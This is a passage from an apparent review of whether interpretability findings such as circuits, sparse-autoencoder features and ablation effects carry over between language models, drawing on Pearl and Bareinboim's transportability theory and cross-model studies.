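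So if a feature from the source model seems to be missing from the target, the target's autoencoder may simply have divided up the activity differently. A researcher can check by training several autoencoders on each model. Lim and colleagues developed a test that needs less compute because it predicts from a single run which features will recur. It uses six statistics, and the best one measures how close a feature's direction is to its nearest neighbours in the list. Given one stable and one unstable feature, the test ranks the stable one higher about 87% of the time.

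The test itself transferred from one Pythia model to another, but needed adjusting for GPT-2 small. A version fitted on Pythia-70M was right 82% of the time on Pythia-410M, compared with 83% for one fitted on Pythia-410M directly. On GPT-2 small it was right only 41% of the time, worse than guessing, because one of the statistics varies far more in GPT-2. Rescaling the statistics to the range observed in GPT-2 raised this to 77%.

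### One list of features for several models

Researchers can train one list of features for several models instead of matching separate lists afterwards. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) did this in *SharedSAE* for four models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. Each model has its own encoder, which converts its activity into strengths on the shared list, and its own decoder, which converts those strengths back into activity. Training sometimes uses all four models jointly to select the active features, and sometimes uses one model to select them for all four.

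The shared list accounted for 80.3% of the variation in the models' activity, compared with 83.1% for separate autoencoders. Selecting 128 features for a token separately for each model gave four sets with an average of 59 features in common. The strengths of a typical feature had a correlation of 0.785 between models, about 1.8 times the correlation from matching separate lists.

Some of this agreement arises because training rewards it. The autoencoder is scored partly on how well it rebuilds one model's activity from another's feature strengths. Ognev and colleagues therefore trained a list of features on three of the models, froze it, and attached the fourth by training only a new encoder and decoder. On average, this described the attached model's activity 98% as well as its own autoencoder did. The frozen list also worked for a model in which three-quarters of the layers use a different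 kind of attention. Even here, though, the new encoder was trained partly to imitate which features were selected for the original models. The team concludes only that a common list can describe all these models well. The experiments support that, but they do not show that autoencoders trained separately on each model would learn the same list.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Researchers can also compare two models' representations without dividing them into features. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed that models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world as they become more capable, even if they differ in architecture, training data, or whether they process text or images.

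Their main measure compares nearest neighbours. For each of 1,000 captioned photographs, for example, a researcher could find the ten others whose captions are closest to its caption in a language model, and the ten others whose images are closest to its image in an image model. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. Unrelated models would score about 1% by chance. The measure doesn't require the models to share a coordinate system, because it uses only which items are near each other within each model.

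Huh and colleagues argue that separately trained models should converge on similar representations, for three reasons. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves less room for models to differ. Larger models are better able to find one of these representations, and training tends to favour simple solutions over complicated ones. How much models have actually converged still has to be measured.

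Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that making models wider or deeper can raise their scores on the usual similarity measures even if the models have not become more alike. To correct for this, they paired each item in one model with a random item in the other and measured how high the scores rose by chance. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence disappeared on measures that compare the overall shape of two representations, but it remained on measures of nearest neighbours. The models increasingly matched in which items were close together, but not in how close those items were. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that this does not settle how to interpret a strong match between neighbours alongside a weak match overall.

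Gröger and colleagues propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on shared neighbourhoods. Even this hypothesis remains unsettled for models of different kinds. Ognev and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Koepke and colleagues that disputes how much such models converge.

Shared neighbourhoods are useful but limited evidence that a causal finding will transfer between models. If two models both place "Mary" near other names, it is reasonable to look for a feature for names in each. But a neighbourhood similarity score does not give the feature's direction in either model, so a researcher could not use it to decide what to ablate or steer. The score also does not show whether later layers use the information.

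### The same feature in a different computation

All these comparisons concern when a feature is active or what information a model contains, whereas a causal finding concerns how a feature affects later computation. Suppose two models both have a feature for "this name has occurred before". In GPT-2 small, S-inhibition heads use information of this kind to reduce the name mover heads' attention to the repeated name. Another model might use it only to decide when to replace a name with a pronoun. The two features could be active on the same tokens, with a correlation of 1, and ablating them would still have different effects.

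Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested how often matching features have matching effects. He studied the easiest case, autoencoders trained with different seeds on the same layer of the same model, using two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. He ablated a feature and, separately, its match, then compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

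Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and length of the list. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches at random, so the passes were not luck. He also made copies of the autoencoders in which every feature kept its direction but responded to different inputs. None of these pairs passed either, although their directions matched perfectly.

Li could predict almost all the results without running the later layers. He predicted that ablating two features would have the same effect if they added nearly the same vectors to the layer where he intervened, and this rule was wrong for at most 1.3% of pairs. The rule works because both ablations feed into the same later layers. Two separately trained models have different later layers, so even a perfect match at one layer would not guarantee the same effect on the output.

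The results from SharedSAE show how large this gap can be between language models. Ognev and colleagues scored how clearly a written description fitted each feature in each model, and these scores correlated at more than 0.9 between models. Scores for the features' effects on the output correlated at only 0.48. Strengthening some features did move all four models towards the same concept. But features that merely detect a particular token never steered the models, and in the comparison of Pythia and Mamba, such features had the closest matches.

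## When an effect measured in one model can be computed for another

Matching features can have different effects, so knowing that a target model has a matching component is not enough to predict what an ablation would do in that model.

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, set out when such a prediction is possible. They call an effect transportable if researchers can compute it for a population they can only observe, using experiments on a different population. Their examples are about patients in two cities, but outsiders who study language models are in much the same position, because they can experiment on an open model but can only observe what a closed one writes.

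Most earlier writing on the subject listed "threats" to a study's wider validity, meaning things that could go wrong when someone applies its results elsewhere. Pearl and Bareinboim asked what would justify applying the results. They remark that researchers prefer "to declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", because a stated assumption invites criticism.

### Equations, arrows and interventions

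A structural causal model has one equation for each variable, which determines its value. Suppose Z is a person's age, X is whether they take a drug and Y is whether they recover from an illness:

Z = f

X = g(Z, other background factors)

Y = h(X, Z, other background factors)

In a causal diagram, each variable has an arrow coming from every other variable in its equation. Here the arrows run from age to drug, from age to recovery and from drug to recovery. The diagram leaves out the exact form of f, g and h, which researchers rarely know. The strongest assumptions in the diagram are its missing arrows. For example, there is no arrow from drug to age, because taking a drug can't change anyone's age.

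The do-operator represents an intervention, so do(X = 1) means deleting the equation for X, setting X to 1 for everyone and leaving the other equations alone. P(Y | do(X = 1)) is the recovery rate if everyone takes the drug, which a randomised trial can measure, while P(Y | X = 1) is the recovery rate among people who chose to take it. The two usually differ. For example, if older people take the drug more often and recover less often, the drug will look worse than it is when judged by the second rate.

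Ablating an attention head is literally a do-operation, because the researcher overwrites the head's activity and lets the rest of the network run as before.

### One trial, three formulas

Pearl and Bareinboim imagine a randomised trial of a drug in Los Angeles. The researchers want to know what the recovery rate would be if everyone in New York took the drug, but they can only collect observational data there. In both cities they record a variable Z, which here puts each person in group A or group B. The following numbers are invented.

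- In the Los Angeles trial, 25% of the treated patients were in group A, and 40% of those recovered. The other 75% were in group B, and 80% of those recovered. The overall recovery rate was 70%.
- In New York, 75% of people are in group A. Among New Yorkers who already take the drug, 90% are.

Suppose that Z is age, group A is the older group, and the cities differ only in how old their residents are. A New Yorker of a given age should then respond to the drug like someone of that age in Los Angeles, so the researchers can reweight the trial's results by New York's ages. With a star marking quantities from New York:

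P\*(y | do(x)) = Σz P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

The symbol Σz means a sum over the groups. This is a transport formula because it combines experimental results from the source with observations of the target. It gives 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 80% = 50%.

Now suppose that Z is language skill and group A is the more skilled group. Skill affects neither who takes the drug nor who recovers, but it goes with age, which nobody recorded. If the two cities have the same mix of ages and New Yorkers simply acquire the skill younger, the difference in Z is irrelevant. The right formula makes no adjustment:

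P\*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x))

The answer is 70%, and reweighting would introduce an error. The results for each skill group don't apply in New York, because a skilled New Yorker is likely to be younger than an equally skilled person in Los Angeles.

In the third example, Z is a biological marker that the drug changes and that in turn affects recovery. Group A has a high level of the marker. Suppose the cities differ only in how people's markers respond to the drug. The relevant weights then come from New Yorkers who take it:

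P\*(y | do(x)) = Σz P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z | x)

This gives 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 80% = 44%. The formula is valid only if no hidden factor influences both whether people take the drug and their marker level. Otherwise, the New Yorkers who take the drug might have had high marker levels even without it.

The same figures therefore lead to 50%, 70% or 44%, depending on what Z is and why it differs between the cities. More data of the same kind would not resolve this because, as Pearl and Bareinboim point out, any observations that fit the story about language skill also fit the story about age.

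### When a transport formula exists

A selection diagram is a causal diagram of two settings with added selection variables, usually labelled S, that mark where the settings may differ. An arrow from S to a variable means that the variable's equation, or the background factors in it, may differ between the settings. If no S points to a variable, the researcher assumes that the same mechanism determines it in both.

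In the age example, S points to age. In the language example, S points to skill but not to age, which is why the formulas differ. In the marker example, S points to a variable on the path from the drug to recovery.

An effect is transportable if the selection diagram, the source's experiments and observations, and the target's observations together determine its value. To check this, researchers write the effect in the target as P(y | do(x), s), where s means "in the target", and try to rewrite it until no term contains both s and the do-operator. Terms with do but not s come from experiments on the source, and terms with s but not do from observing the target.

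For age, the first step is to split the effect by group:

P(y | do(x), s) = Σz P(y | do(x), z, s) × P(z | do(x), s)

The cities differ only in age, so once age is known, the city makes no difference to recovery under the drug, and s drops out of the recovery rates. The drug can't change anyone's age, so do(x) drops out of the age shares. This leaves the transport formula for age:

P(y | do(x), s) = Σz P(y | do(x), z) × P(z | s)

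The permitted rewriting steps are the three rules of Pearl's do-calculus. Each rule lets researchers drop a term or replace an intervention with an observation if the diagram meets a certain condition. Pearl and Bareinboim showed that an effect is transportable if such a rewriting exists, and later work showed that every transportable effect has one. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) gives a procedure that finds the formula whenever one exists.

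### A selection diagram for two language models

In the medical examples, the individuals are people and the populations are cities. For language models, the individuals can be prompts, and each population is the set of prompts one model receives. A simple diagram has three variables: the type of prompt, the activity of the component under study, and the output, such as whether the model gives the right name. Prompt type affects the component's activity, which affects the output. Prompt type also affects the output directly, and this direct effect covers everything the rest of the network does with the prompt.

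One selection variable points to prompt type, since two models may receive different mixes of prompts. Each difference between the models themselves also needs its own selection variable. These differences include architecture, starting parameters, training data, size and later training, such as training to follow instructions. All of them can change how the component responds to a prompt and how the rest of the network uses the component, so each of their variables should point to both the component and the output unless there is evidence to the contrary.

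What a researcher can compute depends on which of these arrows remain:

| What may differ between the models | Target's accuracy after ablation |
|---|---|
| The mix of prompts | Computable by reweighting the source's results |
| How prompts drive the component | Computable, because the ablation overrides this difference |
| How the rest of the network produces the output | Not computable in general without experiments on the target |

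The middle row follows from a general result. Pearl and Bareinboim show that a selection variable pointing only to X never prevents researchers from transporting the effect of X, because do(x) deletes the equation in which the settings differ. For example, people in New York may be more likely to take the drug than people in Los Angeles, but that difference doesn't change what happens if everyone takes it.

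### Reweighting an ablation

Suppose a researcher ablates a head in the source model by setting its activity to zero. On template prompts, which all follow one sentence pattern, accuracy falls from 95% to 55%, a cost of 40 percentage points. On free text it falls from 85% to 75%, a cost of 10 points. The researcher's test set is 80% templates and 20% free text, so the average cost is:

0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 10 = 34 points

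People who use the target model mostly write free text, and only 20% of its prompts resemble the templates. Reweighting gives:

0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 10 = 16 points

This is the transport formula for age, with prompt type in place of age. It assumes that for each type of prompt, the ablation has the same effect in both models. This assumption holds if the only selection variable on the diagram points to prompt type, so that training data, architecture, size, later training and starting parameters make no relevant difference.

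A slightly weaker assumption is enough if the researcher can also measure the target's ordinary accuracy. Suppose the target's prompts drive the head differently, but the rest of the network works in the same way. The source's results then still predict the target's accuracy after ablation:

0.2 × 55% + 0.8 × 75% = 71%

If the target scores 83% without the ablation, the predicted drop is 12 points. Unlike the figure of 16, this prediction doesn't require the untouched models to be equally accurate on each type of prompt. But it does require the ablation to put the head in the same state in both models. Setting the head to zero arguably does this, but setting it to its average activity may not, because that average may differ between models.

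The weights matter only if the effect varies with prompt type, as it sometimes does. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task was still faithful on another version in the same model. On indirect object identification, circuits found with names failed with letters, and vice versa, in all three models tested. In arithmetic and sequence completion, no pair of versions failed in both directions. A single average for an ablation may therefore be safe for some tasks and misleading for others.

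Prompt type can also be a poor proxy, as language skill was for age. If the free text is film reviews in the source model's test set but legal contracts in the target model's traffic, the effect on free text may differ between the two models even if their networks are identical. The researcher would have to find which property of the prompts changes the effect, perhaps the number of names or the distance between them, and reweight by that property.

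### Two targets that look the same from outside

Suppose two possible target models give the same answer to every prompt and are both 90% accurate on some task. One has a backup component, as GPT-2 small does for its name mover heads, and the other doesn't. Ablating the main component lowers accuracy to 88% in the model with the backup and to 50% in the model without it.

A researcher who sees only the target's answers cannot tell which of the two models it is, or whether the ablation would lower its score by 2 points or 40. More prompts would not help, because the two models give the same answers to all of them. Results from the source model don't help either, because the target may differ from the source in whether it has a backup.

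Bareinboim and Pearl use the same method to prove that an effect is not transportable. They construct two complete causal models that fit the selection diagram and imply the same results for everything researchers could learn from the source and from observing the target, but imply different effects in the target. Any formula that uses only this information gives the same answer for both causal models, so it must be wrong for at least one.

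Their simplest proof needs only a component X, an output Y and a hidden coin flip U. All three take the value 0 or 1, and X copies U unless someone intervenes. The models differ only in how they produce Y:

| Model | Rule for Y | Y without intervention | How often Y is 1 after setting X to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 1 if X and U differ | Always 0 | Half the time |
| Target that uses X | 1 if X and U are the same | Always 1 | Half the time |
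| Target that ignores X | Always 1 | Always 1 | Always |

In both targets, an observer who records X and Y sees X vary while Y stays at 1. Only an intervention shows that Y depends on X in one target and not in the other. Recording a component's activity as well as the model's answers is therefore not always enough to tell whether the answers depend on that component.

In a language model, the content of the prompt corresponds to the coin flip because it drives both the component and the rest of the network. Researchers can see the prompt, unlike the coin, but they can't solve the problem by controlling for it, as they often can with a visible common cause. A model given the same prompt always produces the same activity, at least in its first step, so nobody can observe that prompt with the component in a different state. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk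 and colleagues, 2026) lists the missing condition, positivity, among the assumptions needed to infer causes from observation. Positivity requires every value of the treatment that researchers care about to occur in the data.

The marker formula has the same problem. It worked in New York because some New Yorkers already took the drug. A language model runs with ablated heads only when someone intervenes, so there are no natural cases to observe. Activation patching is less affected because the inserted activity occurs naturally on another prompt.

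These proofs cover only what researchers can learn by observing the variables in the diagram, so someone who can read the target's parameters or ablate its components may still be able to tell the two targets apart. Pearl and Bareinboim also describe their results as a worst case, because they allow every equation to take any form. Stronger assumptions can narrow the range of possible answers, but common-sense ones may not narrow it much. For example, if we assume only that ablation never makes a model more accurate, ablation could still lower the accuracy of a target that scores 90% by anywhere from 0 to 90 points.

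### How well the theory fits language models

Bareinboim and Pearl assume that both settings have the same causal diagram. Each variable's equation must have the same inputs in both settings, though it may combine them differently. The assumption is reasonable for two cities, where everyone has an age and a marker level. Two language models share a diagram only after someone has decided which of their components correspond. The theory therefore assumes the correspondence premise and addresses invariance.

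Correspondence can be hard to establish even between closely related models such as GPT-2 small and its retrained copies, so one diagram of heads may not describe both. Bareinboim and Pearl suggest relaxing the assumption of a shared diagram by starting from the target's own. But a researcher who could draw that diagram would already know much of what the experiment on the source was supposed to reveal. Philosophers call this difficulty the extrapolator's circle. Pearl and Bareinboim add that connections present in the source but missing from the target would need a more elaborate diagram.

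A vaguer diagram avoids this problem, because "prompt, then whatever computes the answer, then output" describes every language model. But the less detail a diagram has, the more the models can differ within each of its equations, which makes it harder to justify leaving out a selection variable.

Retraining may also change every mechanism at once. People in Los Angeles and New York have largely the same biology, so researchers can reasonably assume that most equations are the same and look for the exceptions. But two networks trained from different starting parameters may have no parameters in common, so the cautious choice is to add a selection variable for every part of the network. Pearl and Bareinboim note that in this extreme case experiments on the source contribute nothing, and researchers have to work out the effect from the target alone.

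If a developer retrains only the last few layers of an open model, the equations for the earlier layers stay the same. Ablating an early head therefore has the same effect on the activity of the last unchanged layer in both models, given the same prompts. The effect on the output may still differ, because the retrained layers come in between. If someone stitched together the early layers of one studied model and the late layers of another, a researcher might be able to combine an experiment on each.

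*The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) proposes a general method for combining studies in this way. The researcher splits the target effect into parts and takes each part from a study whose population shares the relevant mechanism with the target. Pearl criticises the usual practice of taking a weighted average of all the studies as "averaging apples and oranges to infer properties of bananas." The criticism also applies to averaging ablation effects over several models.

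### From other prompts to other models

Most proposals to use the theory in interpretability have been about prompts. Joshi and colleagues, for example, ask whether it could predict which prompts an edit to a model will work on, though they also ask about other models. The theory suits questions about prompts well because the parameters stay fixed within one model, so every equation is the same and only the mix of prompts differs.

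Even then, transport can fail. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026), which cites Bareinboim and Pearl's work, tested whether a description of a model's choices in one situation predicts its choices in another that is worded differently but has the same payoffs. Across dozens of such situations, the predictions transferred imperfectly for every model tested. Researchers who want to reweight results must therefore record the relevant differences in wording.

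Work that carries results from one model to another tends to use related ideas without selection diagrams. König and colleagues study the effect of changing a training recipe, which includes a model's architecture, data and random seeds. A developer might want to know how much adding mathematical text would improve a large model's reasoning, but be able to afford the experiment only on small ones. They define the effect of a change a on an outcome y under recipe ψ as:

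τ(a, y; ψ) = average of y with the change − average of y without it

Using a small model as a stand-in for a large one without adjustment assumes that τ is the same for both models' recipes. In Pearl and Bareinboim's terms, this is direct transport, as in the language skill example. Scaling laws are formulas fitted to many small models that predict how results change with size. Using them requires only the weaker assumption that any change in the effect with size is predictable.

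The accuracy of these predictions depends on what else changes between the models. König and colleagues cite a team that accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. But several studies have found that laws for model size and amount of data hold only while the composition of the data stays the same. In terms of a selection diagram, the researchers had accounted for size but left out the variable for data composition. König and colleagues stress that experiments on small models alone can't show whether a prediction will hold at a larger scale, so researchers have to test it at that scale.

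Scaling laws also deal with different treatments from ablations. Changing the training recipe produces a new model, while ablating a head changes the activity of a finished one. A scaling law for the benefit of mathematical text would therefore not predict the effect of removing a particular head.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tests a transport assumption. Human or expert judgements of a model's answers are expensive, so evaluators often use scores from a cheaper automatic judge. The paper's method learns on a base system how to convert the judge's scores into human or expert scores, then applies that conversion to other systems. Before relying on it, the evaluator collects some human or expert scores for each new system and checks whether the conversion's average error is zero. The conversion passed this check for a clone of the base system, a stronger model and a version with a different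 prompt, but it overrated a system designed to be unhelpful. The equivalent check for a circuit would be to ablate the component in the target model on a small set of prompts. The target's developer could do this easily, but an outsider who has only the model's answers could not.

The method that comes closest to transferring an intervention itself between models is to map one model's internal activations to the other's. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) ran pairs of models on the same prompts, fitted a linear map from the source's activations to the target's, and used it to convert a steering direction for refusal. When they fitted the map on ordinary questions, the converted direction had on average 54% of the effect of the target's own refusal direction. Adding harmful and harmless requests to the prompts raised the average to 102%.

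Armstrong and colleagues also prove a result that resembles a transport licence. If the two models' activities correspond linearly on the prompts used to fit the map, the converted direction can be wrong only in the part those prompts don't cover. Unlike the shared diagram it replaces, this linear correspondence can be checked without intervening on the target. But checking it requires the target's internal activity, so someone who sees only outputs can't use the method. In the experiments, the team also intervened on each target, testing the target's own refusal direction on it to set the steering strength, so the 54% and 102% are not predictions made from the source and unlabelled prompts alone.

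### Stating the assumptions and knowing when to stop

For most pairs of language models, nobody can yet justify a selection diagram with enough missing arrows to produce a transport formula. Drawing one is still useful because it replaces a general impression that is hard to test, such as that an ablation should have a similar effect because the models are alike, with specific claims that others can dispute. For example, an experiment could refute the claim that instruction training does not change how later layers use a particular head.

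*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about benchmark scores. It recommends that causal claims beyond a benchmark's own setting meet the requirements of causal transport rather than rely on general evidence of robustness. Replicating a finding in five models provides only that general kind of evidence. It may make the same result more likely in a sixth model, but it doesn't identify which mechanism the sixth would have to share with the others.

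When Bareinboim and Pearl's procedure can't find a formula, it proves that transport is impossible and returns the part of the diagram responsible. The researcher then knows that collecting more of the same observations won't help. For the model that may have a backup component, the obstacle is the selection variable that points to the output. Removing it would take evidence that models trained like the target don't develop backups, or an ablation in the target itself.

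## Which differences between models change a circuit

Researchers study which selection variables matter by taking a circuit known from one model and looking for it in models that differ in size, training time, architecture or later training. These experiments test the invariance premise, although few change only one of these factors at a time.

### Size and training time

The cleanest evidence is about size, because the Pythia models differ in size but were all trained on the same text. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) extracted circuits from Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints spread over 300 billion tokens of training. They used four simple tasks: identifying the indirect object, completing a span of years, making a verb agree with its subject, and choosing "he" or "she" for a named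 person. For each model and checkpoint, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

Models of different sizes developed the relevant heads after similar amounts of training text. Most models' induction heads appeared soon after two billion tokens, and name mover heads appeared between two and eight billion. After that, performance stayed steady while individual heads changed function. In Pythia-160M, one head in layer 4 began acting as a name mover after four billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Late in training, the model's main successor head, which raises the score of the next item in a series (such as "Friday" after "Thursday"), lost that behaviour just as a head six layers later gained it.

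To check whether the algorithm had changed too, the team divided the indirect object circuit into three steps: detecting the repeated name, passing this on, and acting on the output. The last step includes copy suppression heads, which lower the score of words that have already appeared, as well as name movers. For each step, the team calculated:

share explained = effect of ablating the expected kinds of head / effect of ablating all heads that could act at that step

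Once the circuit had formed, this share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act on the output. It stayed fairly level through the rest of training and at every size from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

This is good evidence that the outline of the algorithm stays the same across model sizes within one family. The evidence for the details is weaker, since at some steps nearly half of the effect could come from heads that fit none of the expected kinds. Unlike the larger models, Pythia-160M also does not use duplicate token heads. Larger models tended to have larger circuits, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task. A researcher who had studied only Pythia-160M could therefore have predicted most of the kinds of head in Pythia-2.8B, but not how many heads there would be. The team tracked the algorithm on only one of the four tasks.

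The same study found that copy suppression heads have opposite effects on the answer in two model families. In GPT-2 small, they lower the score of the right name and make the model slightly worse at the task, while in Pythia they lower the score of the wrong name and help.

Small models can do all four tasks. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum et al., 2023) studies a harder one, answering multiple-choice questions, in Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. On MMLU, Chinchilla picked the letter of the right answer 68% of the time, while the version with seven billion parameters managed 26%, about the same as guessing. The smaller model scored slightly higher (32%) when judged on the text of the answers instead of the letters, so it apparently had some of the knowledge but could not match an answer to its letter. Researchers could not have found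 the letter-matching circuit in the smaller model first, because that model couldn't do the task.

The methods that had worked on GPT-2 small also worked on Chinchilla, which has 5,120 attention heads and 80 feed-forward blocks. Thirty-two of the heads and 13 of the blocks accounted for 80% of the positive direct effects on the right letter's score, and patching these 45 components from one question into another recovered most of the model's performance. Some of these heads were "correct letter" heads, which attend to the letter of the right answer and copy it to the output. Others mostly attended to one fixed letter, whichever answer was right.

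The team suspected that the correct letter heads pick out "the nth item in a list", and found that three dimensions were enough to hold the information the heads use to find the right letter. If this description were complete, the three-dimensional version should work just as well when the options are labelled with random letters, such as O, E, B and P, but it recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The explanation was therefore incomplete even for other prompts in the same model. The team had no second model with the same circuit, so the study shows that the methods carry over to a large model but does not show that any mechanism carries over.

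### Attention design

Venkatesh argues that architecture affects circuits more than size does. In Pythia, every attention head has its own queries, keys and values. Queries and keys determine where the head attends, and values determine what information it takes from there. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. Each layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B has twelve heads and two such sets, so six heads share each set.

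Venkatesh removed heads one at a time, the most damaging first, and counted how many removals it took to do 80% of the possible damage.

| Task | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Pythia-6.9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a repeated random sequence (induction) | 22 | 6 | 28 | 6 |
| Recalling facts that all the tested models in the family know | 50 | 1 | 93 | 1 |
| Recalling facts that this model knows | 36 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

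At matched sizes, Pythia needed many more removals than Qwen2.5. The gap was in the same direction but smaller for indirect object identification. But there are several reasons to doubt that attention design is the cause.

As Venkatesh acknowledges, the families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. The prompts differed too, with Pythia completing sentences about facts and Qwen2.5 answering questions. The choice of facts alone had a large effect. Pythia-6.9B needed 93 removals for the shared facts but only 4 for the full set of facts it could recall.

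The counts may not use the same unit. Venkatesh explains Qwen2.5's result by noting that removing one set of keys and values disrupts every head that shares it. If each removal in Qwen2.5-1.5B did this, six removals could have disrupted up to 36 heads, more than the 22 in Pythia-1.4B.

Another problem is that in the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the head whose ablation did the most damage was in the first layer, both for facts and for indirect objects. Removing one set of keys and values there cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on facts by 97%. Every later layer builds on the output of the first, so this ablation may have stopped the model from processing text properly. Venkatesh found that ablations in other layers did no such damage, which shows that ablation isn't harmful everywhere, but not that the first-layer head is specific to recalling facts. A better check would be to make the same ablation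 and measure how well the model predicts unrelated text.

Grouped-query attention does not by itself make a circuit easy to locate, judging by a study of models that all use it. In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?", which all six answered with at least 98% accuracy. The team corrupted the prompts by swapping the two numbers, then patched in one head at a time to measure how much of the right answer's lead each head restored.

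Bhardia and colleagues found one or two heads in each of the four Qwen models that seemed to create the signal for "yes" or "no". The two answers became visibly separate in the model's activity only after those heads acted. In Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the answers were already separate before the most important head acted, by about two layers in Llama and seven in Gemma. They conclude that the Qwen circuit does not carry over to the other families, where the computation is spread over many components.

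Their own measurements only partly support this:

| Model | Restored by the top head | Restored by the second head |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 37% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22% | 13% |
| Llama-3-8B | 23% | 9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 8% | 7% |

Llama's top head stands out from the rest more than Qwen2.5-7B's does, so on this measure only Gemma clearly lacks a dominant head. The evidence about where the signal first appears comes from plots of the two directions in which activity varies most, which would not show a signal in any other direction. Llama and Gemma were also the only models labelled as instruction-trained, so later training could explain the difference. In all six models, though, patching the first digit of either number noticeably changed the answer.

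### A replication with new models and new prompts

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, studied what happens when a prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned. One of their prompts was "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can copy "Google" from the prompt or recall "Apple".

GPT-2 small almost always copies, although two of its late heads lower the score of the copied word. The same two heads act as negative name movers in the indirect object circuit. Multiplying their attention to "Google" by five raised the share of factual answers from 4% to about 50%. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025), which re-examined the work, reports that strengthening selected heads in Pythia-6.9B had a similar result.

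*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) repeats the experiments with corrected data. The original prompts were supposed to cover only facts that the model gets right when nothing contradicts them, but GPT-2 small got the fact wrong on nearly half of its 10,000 prompts. The main findings still held in both models after the correction. Attention heads influenced the outcome more than feed-forward blocks did, and a few heads dominated. In GPT-2 small, the intervention raised factual answers from 5% to 46%. However, neither the new results nor the original ones supported the claim that Pythia stores the fact at the position of the subject ("iPhone").

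The findings were weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, which is close to Pythia-6.9B in size. Factual recall and copying still competed, but the heads were much less specialised. Dotsinski and colleagues disabled the one head that clearly favoured copying and, separately, strengthened the two that most favoured the fact. Neither had much effect, and factual answers rose only from 15% to 22%. Llama may spread these functions over more heads, or the team may have picked the wrong ones. They chose heads by converting activity inside the model directly into scores for each word, a method that other researchers have found unreliable in larger models.

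Changing the prompts for GPT-2 small mattered just as much. When the second sentence became a question ("What company developed iPhone?"), 50% of the answers were factual without any intervention. Strengthening the two heads raised this to 94%, but only among prompts where the model gave one of the two expected answers. After the heads were strengthened, it gave neither on about a third of the prompts. The opening word also mattered. After the same intervention, 50% of answers were factual when the prompt began with "Validate" and 31% when it began with "Review".

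The result also depended on the prompts' topic. More than half of the original prompts were about cars or computers, and many product names in these prompts contain the answer, as in "Honda Aviator". Strengthening the heads made factual answers more common than copied ones for cars, computers and telecoms, but copied answers remained more common in every other category. The original figure of about 50% is therefore an average over one mix of topics and would need reweighting for any other.

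### Fine-tuning

Most models that people talk to are trained further after pretraining. Early studies found that this training strengthens existing circuits. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) examined entity tracking, which means keeping track of the things a text mentions. A base model and its fine-tuned versions used largely the same circuit, and the circuit inside the fine-tuned models tracked entities better than the whole base model did.

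Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small on indirect object sentences. Three passes through the data raised the average logit difference from about 3.6 to 11.6, and the heads of the original circuit could produce about 9.3 of the 11.6 on their own. The heads that joined the circuit did jobs that other heads already did, and one backup name mover became a regular name mover. Fine-tuning on sentences with wrong endings damaged particular heads in the circuit without creating a new mechanism, and a little retraining on correct sentences restored them.

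The mechanism survived fine-tuning, but ablating the original groups of heads changed the logit difference much more than it had before. A researcher who used the base model's ablation results to predict those of the fine-tuned model would have chosen the right heads but badly underestimated the effect of ablating them.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, object that these studies chose tasks the models could already do, or fine-tuned on general data. They fine-tuned models with 1.4 to 6.7 billion parameters on arithmetic and other mathematical tasks that the models had done badly. The circuits kept most of their components, but the proportion of connections that changed was two to three times the proportion of components that changed. This suggests that fine-tuning can rewire a circuit when the model has something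 new to learn. Some of the rewiring could be an artefact, though, since Makou and colleagues found that connections changed when they only resampled the words in their prompts.

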